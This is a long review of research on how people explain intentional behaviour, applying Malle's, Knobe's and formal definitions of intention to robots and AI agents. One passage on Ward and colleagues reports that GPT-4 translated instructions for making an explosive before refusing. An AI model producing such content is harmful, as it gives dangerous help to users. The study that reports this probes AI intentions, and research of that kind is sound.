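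The researchers tested both sets of predictions in six studies, mostly by asking American students for explanations in their own words. The figures below are differences between actors and observers in standard deviations, and positive figures are in the predicted direction. The last two columns concern the traditional claim, which can mean that observers refer more to the person or that they refer more to traits.

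| Study | Reasons over causal histories | Beliefs over desires | Verb dropped | Person or situation | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviors that 139 students recalled explaining | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2. Behaviors the researchers chose, 221 students | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 3. Recorded conversations, 76 students | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| 4. Surprising or puzzling actions, 398 students | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
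| 5. Personal conflicts, 46 matched pairs | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| 6. Personal stories, 15 matched pairs | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.05 | −0.43 |
| Average, with three further studies | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

In the first study, actors gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories for an intentional action, while observers gave 0.70 and 1.14. But people may choose different sorts of behavior to explain when they think about themselves. Knobe and Malle report that actors mostly wonder about their own experiences and observers about other people's actions. The researchers therefore had everyone in the second study explain the same kinds of behavior, such as teasing somebody or giving to charity, and the three predicted differences remained. All three also appeared in the third study, in explanations that people gave in conversation without being asked by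 the researchers. The difference in dropped verbs was not statistically significant in the last two studies, which were small.

Later studies also tested possible causes of these differences. Observers who knew the actor well, or had watched the action, did not give a higher proportion of reasons. In the sixth study, though, observers who were told to make a stranger look good gave 1.81 reasons on average, compared with 1.04 from other observers and 1.79 from actors. Observers can evidently work out reasons but often don't make the effort. Observers who knew the actor did give more beliefs in the fifth study. Friends, partners and relatives explaining the other side's behavior in a conflict gave 0.98 beliefs on average, compared with 0.60 from strangers explaining the same behavior. The fourth study found no such difference, perhaps because its participants picked the actions and could choose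 ones they understood.

Of all the explanations, 44 percent gave reasons and another 23 percent mentioned mental states as causes or causal histories. Only 5 percent mentioned a stable trait, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people mainly explain behavior by character.

This evidence is fairly strong for everyday human actions, although it comes from one research group and a coding scheme built on that group's own theory. The same coders also classified every explanation in the traditional terms, so the older claim was tested fairly. It is less clear how far the findings extend to strange behavior. Korman and Malle point out in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?* (2016) that the evidence for mental-state explanations comes from ordinary behaviors, for which people have ready scripts. In the fourth study, which asked about puzzling actions, observers explaining strangers gave slightly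 more causal histories (0.49) than reasons (0.46). A robot that turns away from an apparently clear corridor is likely to puzzle people too.

### Böhm and Pfister's rival network

Böhm and Pfister agree with Malle that people classify a behavior before they explain it, but propose seven categories: goals, lasting dispositions, temporary states, intentional actions, outcomes, uncontrollable events, and attributes of whatever the behavior is directed at, such as the difficulty of an exam. The same categories apply to behaviors and their explanations, and thirteen rules link them. For example, goals cause actions, temporary states cause goals, and dispositions cause temporary states. People can therefore build chains of explanations, such as that John is kind, so he felt sorry for an old woman with a heavy bag, so he wanted to help, so he carried it.

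Böhm and Pfister disagree with Malle most sharply about beliefs. They class thoughts as temporary states, along with emotions and bodily conditions, and hold that only goals cause actions directly. On their account, "it thought the corridor was blocked" and "its battery was low" would be explanations of the same type. Malle holds that a belief can be a reason just as a desire can, and he distinguishes both from background moods and bodily conditions.

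In Böhm and Pfister's first experiment, 50 students gave one explanation for each of 20 imagined behaviors, and coders fit 913 of the 1,000 answers into the seven categories. Of the 184 explanations of actions, only 28 gave a goal, while 60 gave a temporary state, 38 a disposition and 34 an attribute of the object. Böhm and Pfister still regard goals as the typical explanation of actions, because participants seldom used goals to explain anything else. They accept the other answers as indirect causes. But if indirect causes count, their rules exclude only other actions and outcomes as explanations of an action. Only 5 of the 184 answers fell into those two categories, so the result fits the model but is not a very strict test of it.

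Their second experiment gave 22 students ten seconds to think of a particular type of explanation for a behavior. Students produced an average of 0.64 explanations out of a possible three when the rules provided no link, and more than two when they did. Böhm and Pfister had also expected direct causes to come more easily than remote ones, but students averaged 2.05 for direct causes and 2.38 for causes three steps away. They suggest that a direct cause, such as the goal of an action, often seems too obvious to mention. That would apply less to a robot whose goal the listener does not know.

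The two groups also disagree about actors and observers. Böhm and Pfister's observers gave 99 explanations by disposition and their actors 47, much as Jones and Nisbett had claimed. This may be because the participants only imagined the behaviors, since Malle's review found the same difference in studies of hypothetical events. Dropped verbs may also have contributed. An actor who says "the bag was heavy" may be giving a belief, but a coder using the seven categories would record an attribute of the bag. Actors did give more explanations of that type, 164 compared with 87. But this can explain only a small part of the difference, because most such explanations were for emotions and evaluations, which people don't explain by reasons.

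Malle's scheme is more useful for explaining the robot's choice of route, because it separates a mistaken belief from a low battery. Böhm and Pfister's scheme is more useful for explaining why the medication arrived late, because they distinguish outcomes from accidents and trace each back through a chain of causes, while Malle puts all unintended results under cause explanations.

### Are reasons different from causes?

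Attribution theorists disputed the distinction between reasons and causes well before Malle adopted it. Buss argued in 1978 that they had confused the two, and several critics replied over the next few years, including Locke and Pennington, who treated reasons as one kind of cause. For example, if Jessie punished her son because she thought he had broken the window, her belief surely helped cause the punishment.

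Malle and colleagues can accept this, since they write that reasons are connected to actions by causal force as well as by the logic of practical reasoning. Reason explanations differ from cause explanations in their further assumptions of subjectivity and rationality. Böhm and Pfister cite Malle's finding that the same behavior seems intentional to listeners when someone explains it by a reason and unintentional when someone explains it by a cause. If Sally hit Bill because she was angry with him, she probably meant to, but if she hit him because she stumbled, she did not.

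Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, doubts that ordinary people think of beliefs as causes. Many psychologists rely on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not do it for that reason, and that the difference is whether the reason caused the action. Curry considers this argument unsound. He prefers Gilbert Ryle's view that people who mention a belief place the action in a wider pattern of living, and he thinks Malle's own experiments fit this view well. On such a view, "it thought the corridor was blocked" might lead the nurse to expect the robot to avoid the corridor on its next trip too, without implying that a stored belief made it turn.

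Malle's coded explanations cannot settle this, because people would say "because she thought" on either view. But his four modes do not depend on the answer, because coders can tell whether a speaker is presenting something as the agent's own reason for acting without knowing how the speaker thinks beliefs work.

Brain imaging also raises doubt about whether people need a special way of thinking to explain behavior. *Folk Explanations of Behavior* (2015) reports that explaining social and nonsocial situations activated a common set of brain regions. However, Malle points out in *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) that autistic children have great difficulty reasoning about mental states but reason about physical causes at least as well as average. The two findings are compatible if people use some of the same mental processes for both tasks but need additional concepts, such as belief and intention,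 to explain what others do.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) describes how people act, then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopt them. The actors in Malle's studies may have given more reasons partly because they were good at inventing them. Malle and colleagues leave open whether actors recall their reasons or construct them to make an impression. Their theory concerns what people assume when they explain an action, so it can be true even if some of those explanations are false. But a coder who marks an explanation as a reason has established only how the speaker presented the action, and would need other evidence to show that the agent acted for that reason.

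## When do people judge that a machine acted intentionally?

Before people choose one of Malle's modes of explanation, they judge the action's intentionality, meaning whether the agent did it on purpose. In 1997, Malle and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published experiments on how people make this judgment. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) summarized the experiments for lawyers.

In the first experiment, participants rated 20 behaviors from 0 (not at all intentional) to 7 (completely intentional). About half of them first read a definition, which said that a person acts intentionally when they have a reason for the act and choose to do it. The definition had no effect on how well people agreed, which suggests that they already shared a concept of intentionality. Malle and Nelson report a reliability of 0.99, but that figure is for the group's average ratings, which are much steadier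 than individual ones. The ratings of any two participants correlated at 0.64 on average, so two people could easily disagree about a borderline case. Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, repeated the experiment with 46 people and then with 817, and again found high agreement and no sign that the definition mattered.

### Five components

Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Twenty gave only synonyms, such as "on purpose". In the other answers, coders found four components. The most common was an intention, meaning that the person decided or planned to act (51 percent). The others were a belief about the act or its consequences (39 percent), a desire for some outcome (27 percent), and awareness of the act while performing it (23 percent). No student mentioned all four, so the researchers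 assembled the list from partial answers.

The students left out skill, which some philosophers consider necessary. Malle and Knobe therefore told 141 students about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and misses badly on his second. Most (77 percent) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16 percent said he hit it intentionally. In another version he hits it twice in a row, and 55 percent said even the first hit was intentional.

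In a further experiment, 132 students read about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. The versions differed in whether David wanted to see the movie, whether he had heard that tails meant going, and whether he had learned to make coins land the way he liked. When David had both the desire and the belief, 81 percent said he tried to get tails, compared with 21 percent when he had only the desire and 31 percent when he had only the belief. Whether students said he got tails intentionally also depended on his skill. When he had the desire, the belief and the skill, 76 percent said he did, compared with 3 percent when he lacked only the skill.

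Malle and Knobe concluded that people credit an agent with an intention if it has a suitable desire and belief, and say that it acted intentionally if it also has skill and awareness. Of these five components (desire, belief, intention, skill and awareness), awareness has the weakest evidence, because every version of the coin story implied that David knew what he was doing.

### Did the robot take the detour intentionally?

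A nurse who applied these components to the delivery robot's detour could easily attribute a desire to the robot, at least in Dennett's modest sense, because it has a destination and keeps adjusting its route until it gets there.

The belief has to connect the act to the outcome. The route planner represents this connection because it compares the total for the detour with the total for the blocked corridor. A reinforcement-learning robot may not make this comparison. It may turn left only because turning left in front of bulky objects earned more reward in training, and it is debatable whether that amounts to believing that the detour leads to the ward.

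An intention implies a decision that the agent sticks to. A BDI robot has a plan to stick to, whereas a robot with a simple planner may recalculate the whole route several times a second and choose the detour again each time. The two robots would look the same in the corridor. A nurse would probably credit both with an intention, while an engineer might credit only the first.

Skill is the easiest component to check, because the hospital can count how often the robot reaches the ward by the longer route. If its wheels slipped and it rolled into the side corridor by chance, it did not take the detour intentionally, even if the result was convenient.

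Awareness is the hardest condition to judge. The robot's nearest equivalent is a running estimate of where it is and which route it is following. If its map is off by one corridor, it might travel the whole detour while its estimate places it in the usual corridor. People would recognize this as a lack of awareness, and on Malle and Knobe's account the robot would not be taking the detour intentionally. But their experiments don't show whether an accurate estimate is enough or whether awareness requires consciousness, because David is human and people take his consciousness for granted. People don't seem to dwell on this problem with robots, though. When Thellman and colleagues asked people to rate how intentional a humanoid robot's actions were, the ratings resembled those for a person.

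### Foreseen harms and benefits

The five components also fail to predict some judgments about humans. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company's vice-president who tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Some participants read this story, and others read it with "help" in place of "harm".

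In both versions the chairman foresees the effect and does not want it, so on the five-component account he brings it about unintentionally. But 82 percent of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 23 percent said he helped it intentionally. Knobe got similar results with a second pair of stories and concluded that moral considerations affect how people use the word "intentionally".

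According to *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* (Knobe and Burra, 2006), people apply the word "intention" based on the agent's state of mind, but apply "intentionally" based partly on whether the behavior is good or bad. So someone can judge that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but had no intention of harming it. Researchers who ask whether a robot "intended" an effect may therefore get different answers from those who ask whether it acted "intentionally".

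In *The Knobe Effect*, Feltz divides the rival explanations into those that refer to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. Adams and Steadman offered one that doesn't. They suggested that people answer "yes" to the question about harm to show that they blame the chairman, because "no" would sound like excusing him. Others have proposed that the urge to blame distorts the judgment itself.

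Machery (2008) explained the difference by the concept of intentional action, but without appealing to morality. He proposed that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepted in return for profit, and that they regard accepting a cost as intentional. For example, a customer who pays an extra dollar for a drink pays it intentionally, although he only wanted the drink.

Quillien and German offer a definition that also explains the results. According to *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025), they hold that an agent brought about an effect intentionally if its attitude toward the effect caused the effect. A chairman who cared about the environment might have stopped the harmful program, so the chairman's indifference made a difference to whether the harm occurred. It made no difference to the benefit, because a chairman who cared would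 have gone ahead with the helpful program too.

The delivery robot could be in the same position as the chairman. Suppose the detour passes a room where patients nap after lunch, and the robot's rattling wakes them. The robot's map records the noise and the nap times, so it predicts that the route will wake the patients, but its settings attach no penalty to waking them. Would people say that it woke them intentionally?

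Each of these explanations gives some reason to expect that fewer people would say the robot acted intentionally than said so of the chairman. If people say "intentionally" to blame someone, they may not say it of a robot when they would rather blame the hospital. On Machery's account, people would call the waking intentional only if they saw it as a cost to the robot, although nothing in its settings counts it as one. On Quillien and German's account, they would have to compare the robot with one that cared about sleeping patients, which may not occur to them. An experiment that found a smaller difference between harms and benefits for robots than for people would therefore not show which explanation is right.

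### A robot that pollutes groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked people what an agent knew and wanted when its action had a harmful side effect. A complete machine version of Knobe's experiment would also include a helpful side effect, and would ask whether the machine brought about each side effect intentionally. The 513 participants, all in the United States, read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company, or an AI robot that "can make its own decisions". In half the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The weather was either dry, so many people fell ill, or rainy, so nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated statements about Jarvis from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

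Participants who read that Jarvis knew about the pollution agreed that it knew, whichever type of agent it was. Participants were more inclined to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water when it knew, but the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale for all three agents. Overall, the type of agent had no significant effect on either rating, although when people fell ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the employee's.

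Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant "knew" literally. They had participants rate four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew, that it "knew" (in quotation marks), that it had information, and that it was aware. Participants did not prefer the more cautious wordings for the robot, as would be expected if they spoke of its knowledge only figuratively. Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really attribute mental states to machines.

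This conclusion seems too strong. Participants had read that "Jarvis knows this", so those who agreed that the robot knew were repeating what they had read. They could also agree with all four statements instead of having to choose between them. The ratings of desire are more informative, because the story left open what Jarvis wanted. They suggest that people don't infer from a robot's indifference to a harm that it wanted the harm, just as they don't for a human. But Knobe's participants called the harm intentional even though the chairman had said he only wanted profit, so we can't tell from the low ratings whether people would say the robot polluted the water intentionally.

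Other studies that Stuart and Kneer review suggest that people's judgments depend on the kind of intention. In one, people attributed deceptive intentions to robots as readily as to humans. In another, they were unwilling to attribute artistic intentions to AI systems, although they accepted that the systems' products could be art. In Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), people attributed mental states to an AI system more readily, and blamed it more, when they thought it had greater cognitive capacities.

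### Duff's test for a robot trained by reward

Courts usually leave "intent" undefined and rely on jurors' shared understanding of it, but some legal theorists have tried to define it. In 1990 Antony Duff proposed that a person intends an act to bring about an outcome if they want the outcome, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin apply this definition to model-free reinforcement-learning agents, which in effect look up each action in their policy and have no model of the world to predict its effects with.

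Suppose a delivery robot of this type earns a reward for each on-time delivery. Ashton and Franklin would say the reward gives it something like a desire for on-time deliveries. During training, turning left at obstacles led to more on-time deliveries, so the algorithm made left turns more likely. One could call this tendency to turn left a belief that turning left helps, and the robot now turns left because of it. But they admit that this may be "stretching belief too far", since the robot cannot represent the delivery that the turn will lead to.

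They therefore also consider Duff's test of failure, under which an agent intends an effect if the agent would consider the action a failure without it. Judged by the robot's reward, its trip would be a failure if the delivery were late. The trip would be just as successful if the napping patients slept through the noise, so the robot did not intend to wake them.

To apply the test to a machine, Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for something like disappointment. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation, and an engineer can check whether the actual reward falls short. This is only a rough measure of failure "in the agent's own eyes", because a shortfall shows that a trip went worse than the robot estimated, but not which missing effect was responsible. Ashton and Franklin also conclude that such an agent may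 count as intentional only in combination with the environment it was trained in, which a nurse on the ward never sees.

### What if the outcome were guaranteed?

Formal definitions of intention consider an act's effects one at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent assigns probabilities to how the world works and a utility (a number for how good it is) to each way things could turn out, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. On their definition, the agent intended to affect an outcome if some alternative act would be at least as good once that outcome is fixed at the value the chosen act would give it.

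That test identifies what an agent is trying to affect, but not which result it intends. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but the patient could live or die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended result is the best one the agent considers possible, which here is a cure. They concede that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when success is unlikely, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

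What counts as intended also depends on how the model is set up. In one example, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. The bystander counts as intending only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, but as intending his death if a single variable covers both.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, built on this definition and corrected a flaw in it. They describe a video recommender that earns utility whenever the user watches. Some users fall asleep with the app still playing, which suits the recommender perfectly, although it cannot make them do so. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends this result because it is the best one possible. Ward and colleagues exclude outcomes that the agent does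 not believe it can influence. In their simplest version, an agent that chose act *a* intended outcome *o* if there is an alternative act *a′* for which

utility of *a* ≤ utility of *a′* with *o* guaranteed.

The full definition also covers agents with several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. It uses the smallest set of outcomes that together satisfy the inequality, to exclude incidental effects.

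Nobody can read a trained network's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioral test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behavior. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained on such levels kept running right even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it was not running to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course, so they did intend to get the coin.

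The test is harder to interpret for language models. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, a model from 2023, to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. It kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple, so it was not just reacting to any fruit. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions until the user's addition named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test detects that an agent's behavior changed, but an observer still has to work out why.

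### Where the verdicts part

To apply the simple version of Ward and colleagues' definition to the robot that wakes the patients, suppose the robot gets 100 points for arriving on time and loses 70 for the length of the detour. If it instead waits until someone moves the cart and then takes the usual corridor, it loses 40 points and arrives late.

| What the robot does | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes the detour, arrives on time, wakes the patients | 100 − 70 = 30 |
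| Waits and arrives late | 0 − 40 = −40 |
| Waits, with arrival on time guaranteed | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| Waits, with the patients certain to wake anyway | 0 − 40 = −40 |

Suppose a robot carrying medication takes a detour instead of waiting, and the detour gets the medication there on time but wakes patients. The robot intended to arrive on time, because waiting would have been better than the detour if the medication were certain to arrive on time anyway. It did not intend to wake the patients, because the detour would still have been better even if they were certain to wake anyway.

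The five components lead to the same verdicts here. The robot has a goal of arriving on time, a forecast that the detour will get it there on time, and the skill to follow the route. A person who also grants it an intention and awareness should therefore say that it arrived on time intentionally. It has no goal of waking anyone, so it did not wake anyone intentionally.

The formal definition and the folk components lead to different judgments when an agent succeeds by luck. Suppose the robot pushes a heavy door that it can open about once in twenty attempts, and this time the door opens. Ward and colleagues count the opening as intended, however unlikely it was, because the robot would not have pushed if the door were going to open anyway. Most people would probably say that the robot was trying to open the door but did not open it intentionally, as people said of the novice's lucky dart.

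The formal definition and the five components may both differ from what people say about side effects. If people treat the robot like the chairman, most will say that it woke the patients intentionally. The legal concept of indirect intent comes closer to this judgment. It covers side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow. Ward and colleagues leave it out, but including it would not reproduce Knobe's results either. Suppose the robot also foresees that the detour will open some automatic doors and let fresh air into a stuffy day room. Under indirect intent, the robot aired the room intentionally, but only 23 percent of Knobe's participants said the equivalent about the chairman.

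## How do people explain the behavior of robots and AI agents?

If a nurse thinks a delivery robot took a detour on purpose, Malle's theory implies that she will explain it by the robot's reasons, as she would explain a porter's detour. But Malle developed the theory for human behavior. A nurse could accept that the robot acts on purpose and still explain the detour by the robot's programming. She could also describe what the robot "thought" without believing that it thinks.

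### A person and a robot in the same kitchen

Thellman and colleagues compared how people judge the same behavior by a person and by a robot. They showed 90 university students in Sweden eight things that "Ellis" did in a kitchen, each with a picture and a sentence. Ellis was a woman for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Four of the behaviors were desirable, such as mopping the floor or making a fantastic cake, and four were undesirable, such as burning the cake or lying about having cooked the dinner. Students rated how intentional each behavior was on a seven-point scale.

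| Average rating of intentionality | Woman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| All eight behaviors | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Four desirable behaviors | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| Four undesirable behaviors (calculated from the rows above) | 2.88 | 3.32 |

The overall averages are nearly equal only because two differences cancel out. Thellman and colleagues write in their results that students rated three of the four undesirable behaviors as less intentional when the robot did them, but in their discussion they write that students rated three of the four as more intentional. The discussion is almost certainly right. Each student rated four behaviors of each kind, so the missing averages for undesirable behaviors can be calculated from the averages in the paper, and the robot's is higher. Students also found it more plausible that the robot had a conscious goal when it burned the cake (2.3, compared with 1.4 for the woman)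 or broke a glass (2.5, compared with 1.6).

Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoid robots as more malevolent than humans and less inclined to do good. A more mundane explanation is that the students were less sure about the robot than about the human. Both of the robot's averages are closer to the middle of the scale, and on all ten questions the students agreed with one another a little less about the robot. A rating of 2.3 also means most of them doubted that the robot had any goal in burning the cake. The difference across the four undesirable behaviors was not statistically significant.

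The students then rated seven possible causes of each behavior, taken from Böhm and Pfister's categories. Of the 56 comparisons between the woman and the robot (the paper gives 58), 12 showed a significant difference, and nine of those concerned goals or dispositions. For five of the eight behaviors, students found a disposition less plausible as a cause when the robot acted than when the woman did. But the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", so the students may have accepted that the robot had stable tendencies but not that it had a personality.

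The two sets of ratings are similar partly because of the questionnaire. None of the seven causes mentioned programming or a malfunction, so a student who thought the robot burned the cake because of a software error had no obvious way to say so. The questionnaire also had no separate entry for beliefs.

### Explanations in people's own words

Free explanations avoid this problem. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, de Graaf and Malle (2019) used Malle's distinctions to analyze what people wrote about robots and humans. *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Thellman and de Graaf, cites that work as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans.

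How similar the explanations look depends on how researchers code "because it was programmed to". De Graaf and Malle treated references to programming as explanations of intentional behavior. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, classified them as mechanistic. The first choice fits Malle's scheme, in which programming can be a causal history and the robot may still have acted on purpose. The second fits Dennett's account, in which a speaker who mentions programming has taken the design stance. Many speakers probably aren't thinking clearly of either idea, so the coding rule determines whether their answers count as talk about a mind.

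The same difficulty affects *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025). Kopecka and Such showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a Toyota robot with a gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. Each participant read descriptions of ten chores the robot had done and, for each chore, wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give. This produced 600 explanations per robot. The share that attributed mental capacities to the robot was 64 percent for the Toyota robot, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine.

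Nearly all of these explanations concerned what the robot perceived, knew, had learned or wanted. Only four mentioned a feeling, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as attributing perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as attributing a desire. Malle would also call these reasons, with the mental verb left out, if the speaker saw the action as intentional. But someone can say that a thermostat turned on the heating because "the room was cold" without attributing perception to the thermostat. The percentages are therefore better evidence that people mention the robot's surroundings and purposes than that they think it has a mind.

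The participants' choice of words is more informative. Those who saw the Toyota robot were more likely to write that it had scanned something or used a sensor, where others might write that it "saw" or "noticed". They also mentioned the user's request more often. References to programming were about equally common for all three robots. Appearance seems to have some effect on how people explain a robot, but the overall correlation with human-likeness was weak (0.18). Some other feature of these robots could also be the cause, since there was only one robot at each level of human-likeness.

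### Strange offers and suspected tricks

Household chores have obvious purposes, but Lebrun and colleagues tested a stranger action, in which a speaker calls out to a driver looking for a parking space and offers one. In half the versions, the speaker also offers the driver $10 to park there. The speaker was either the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro or one of five robots, including the Geminoid, a lifelike copy of him.

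The 664 American participants were more suspicious when the offer included money. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of "phantom costs", meaning hidden motives or risks, was 4.55 with the $10 and 3.10 without it. They were most suspicious of Ishiguro (4.79), followed by the Geminoid (4.08).

Participants also wrote why they thought the speaker had made the offer. Only two explained Ishiguro's offer mechanistically, for example by saying he was doing what he was designed to do. For the robots, such explanations were common when the offer was just a parking space. When a robot added $10, participants gave fewer mechanistic explanations and more mentalistic ones, which referred to its intentions, desires or beliefs. The robots' appearance did not clearly affect how often participants gave mentalistic explanations, even though the Geminoid looks almost exactly like Ishiguro and the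 robot Jibo hardly looks human.

This result counts against the idea that people simply fall back on the design stance whenever a machine behaves oddly. Lebrun and colleagues point out that someone who gets extra snacks from a vending machine will probably conclude that it is broken. The robot's offer to pay drivers to park may be harder to dismiss as a fault because the robot put it into words and addressed it to the driver. An ordinary offer of parking is also easier to explain mechanistically, since the coders counted "doing its job" as mechanistic and few people know of a job that involves paying drivers to park.

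Some participants thought a person was controlling the robot remotely. Their suspicion of this imagined controller rose almost point for point with their suspicion of the robot. They may have been thinking of a human's motives when they explained the robot's offer. If so, their mentalistic explanations are weak evidence of how they regarded the robot itself.

People may also explain a robot's behavior by second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another agent thinks or intends. In an experiment that Thellman and de Graaf summarize, 155 people watched a video in which someone distracted the robot Pepper and moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. A belief about where the ball is would be a first-order belief. Nineteen percent of participants explained Pepper's behavior by a second-order belief, that the person was deceiving it. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*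 (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) reports the research in full.

Those participants were less willing than the others to accept unfair offers from the robot when dividing resources with it. They may have found an unfair offer more insulting from a robot that seemed to understand people. But the researchers did not assign participants their views of Pepper, so the difference may instead arise because people who readily suspect deception are also quicker to reject a bad deal. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs and have no working theory of mind. If so, about one participant in five credited Pepper with an ability it did not have.

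### Explaining a car by its purpose

A teleological explanation explains behavior by the purpose it serves, and need not mention beliefs. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied such explanations with 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply because a ball has rolled into the road from behind a truck.

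In the first part of the experiment, 54 people each watched seven scenes and responded to four prompts about each one. They described what the car did, explained why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, explained how the scene had influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would make it act differently. This produced 1,347 usable answers. In the second part, 382 other people rated all the answers except the descriptions. Each of these answers received five to seven ratings of its quality and of how much it concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions.

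People rated an answer higher the more it seemed to be about the car's purpose. Perceived purpose predicted these ratings better than references to other road users, the road layout or traffic laws did. In one scene, the car turns a corner and stops at a crossing. An answer that said it did this to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe got an average rating of 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" got 2.06. Even when people were only describing the scene, 138 of their 361 answers contained phrases that the researchers counted as signs of purpose. These phrases included "in order to", but also "have to", which doesn't always express a purpose.

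This does not mean explanations should leave out causes. Of the rated answers, 73 percent combined at least two types of explanation. Answers about how the scene influenced the car scored about as well as answers about why the car acted, and both scored better than suggestions for changing the scene. But the raters were judging how well each answer explained the car's behavior, which the people who suggested changes had not been trying to do.

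Gyevnar and colleagues also told half the writers that the blue car was self-driving, and called it simply a "car" for the rest. On average, raters judged the two groups' answers equally good and equally concerned with purpose. The researchers conclude that people have "no qualms" about referring to the beliefs, desires and intentions of autonomous vehicles. The comparison doesn't support a claim that broad, because all the raters were told the car was self-driving and only the writers' descriptions differed. The raters were also asked about purpose but not separately about beliefs. A writer can say that a car slowed down to let people cross while thinking only of what its engineers built it to do.

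### Do people believe that the robot has a mind?

Someone who describes a robot's behavior in mental terms may deny, when asked directly, that it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) cite research by Fussell and colleagues (2008) on this point in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, and argue that researchers should distinguish what mental states people ascribe to robots from whether people think robots have minds.

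People's answers also depend on which descriptions they can choose from. In experiments by Fiala and colleagues, participants could say that a robot "identified" or "knew" the location of a box, and they preferred "identified", the wording without a mental state. Marchesi and colleagues' InStance Test (2019), a questionnaire about a humanoid robot, also contrasts mentalistic and mechanistic descriptions of the same behavior. Lebrun and colleagues report that respondents to this test were biased toward the mechanistic descriptions. The students who rated Ellis had no mechanistic option, which may be one reason the robot's ratings were so close to the woman's.

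Researchers disagree about which mental states people ascribe to robots. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people credit robots with abilities such as planning and memory, but not with experiences such as fear and pain. Sytsma and Machery (2010) found that people were reluctant to ascribe only those experiences that feel good or bad. Their participants accepted that a robot sees red but not that it feels pain. Thellman and Ziemke suspect that such disagreements arise partly because participants can interpret a question about a robot's mental states as a question about whether those states are real.

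Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies in 2022 and found that researchers used terms such as "mind perception", "theory of mind" and "intentional stance" for what seemed to be one phenomenon. They recommended calling it "attribution". Datteri (2025) accepts the recommendation but objects that human-robot interaction researchers rarely define the word.

Datteri asks what would make it true that John attributes to a robot the belief that an object is a toy horse. He concludes that attributing a belief to the robot means believing that the robot has it. John's ability to reason about minds is not enough, because he has the same ability when he attributes a different belief or none. The attribution also cannot consist in his saying certain words or moving in a certain way. If Datteri is right, nobody can attribute mental states to a robot without some commitment to their being real.

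People can still make the same remark for different reasons. Datteri describes several "folk-ontological stances", or sets of beliefs that ordinary people may hold about whether a robot has mental states. Five nurses could each understand "the robot thought the corridor was blocked" differently.

| Stance | What the nurse believes |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot really has a belief about the corridor. |
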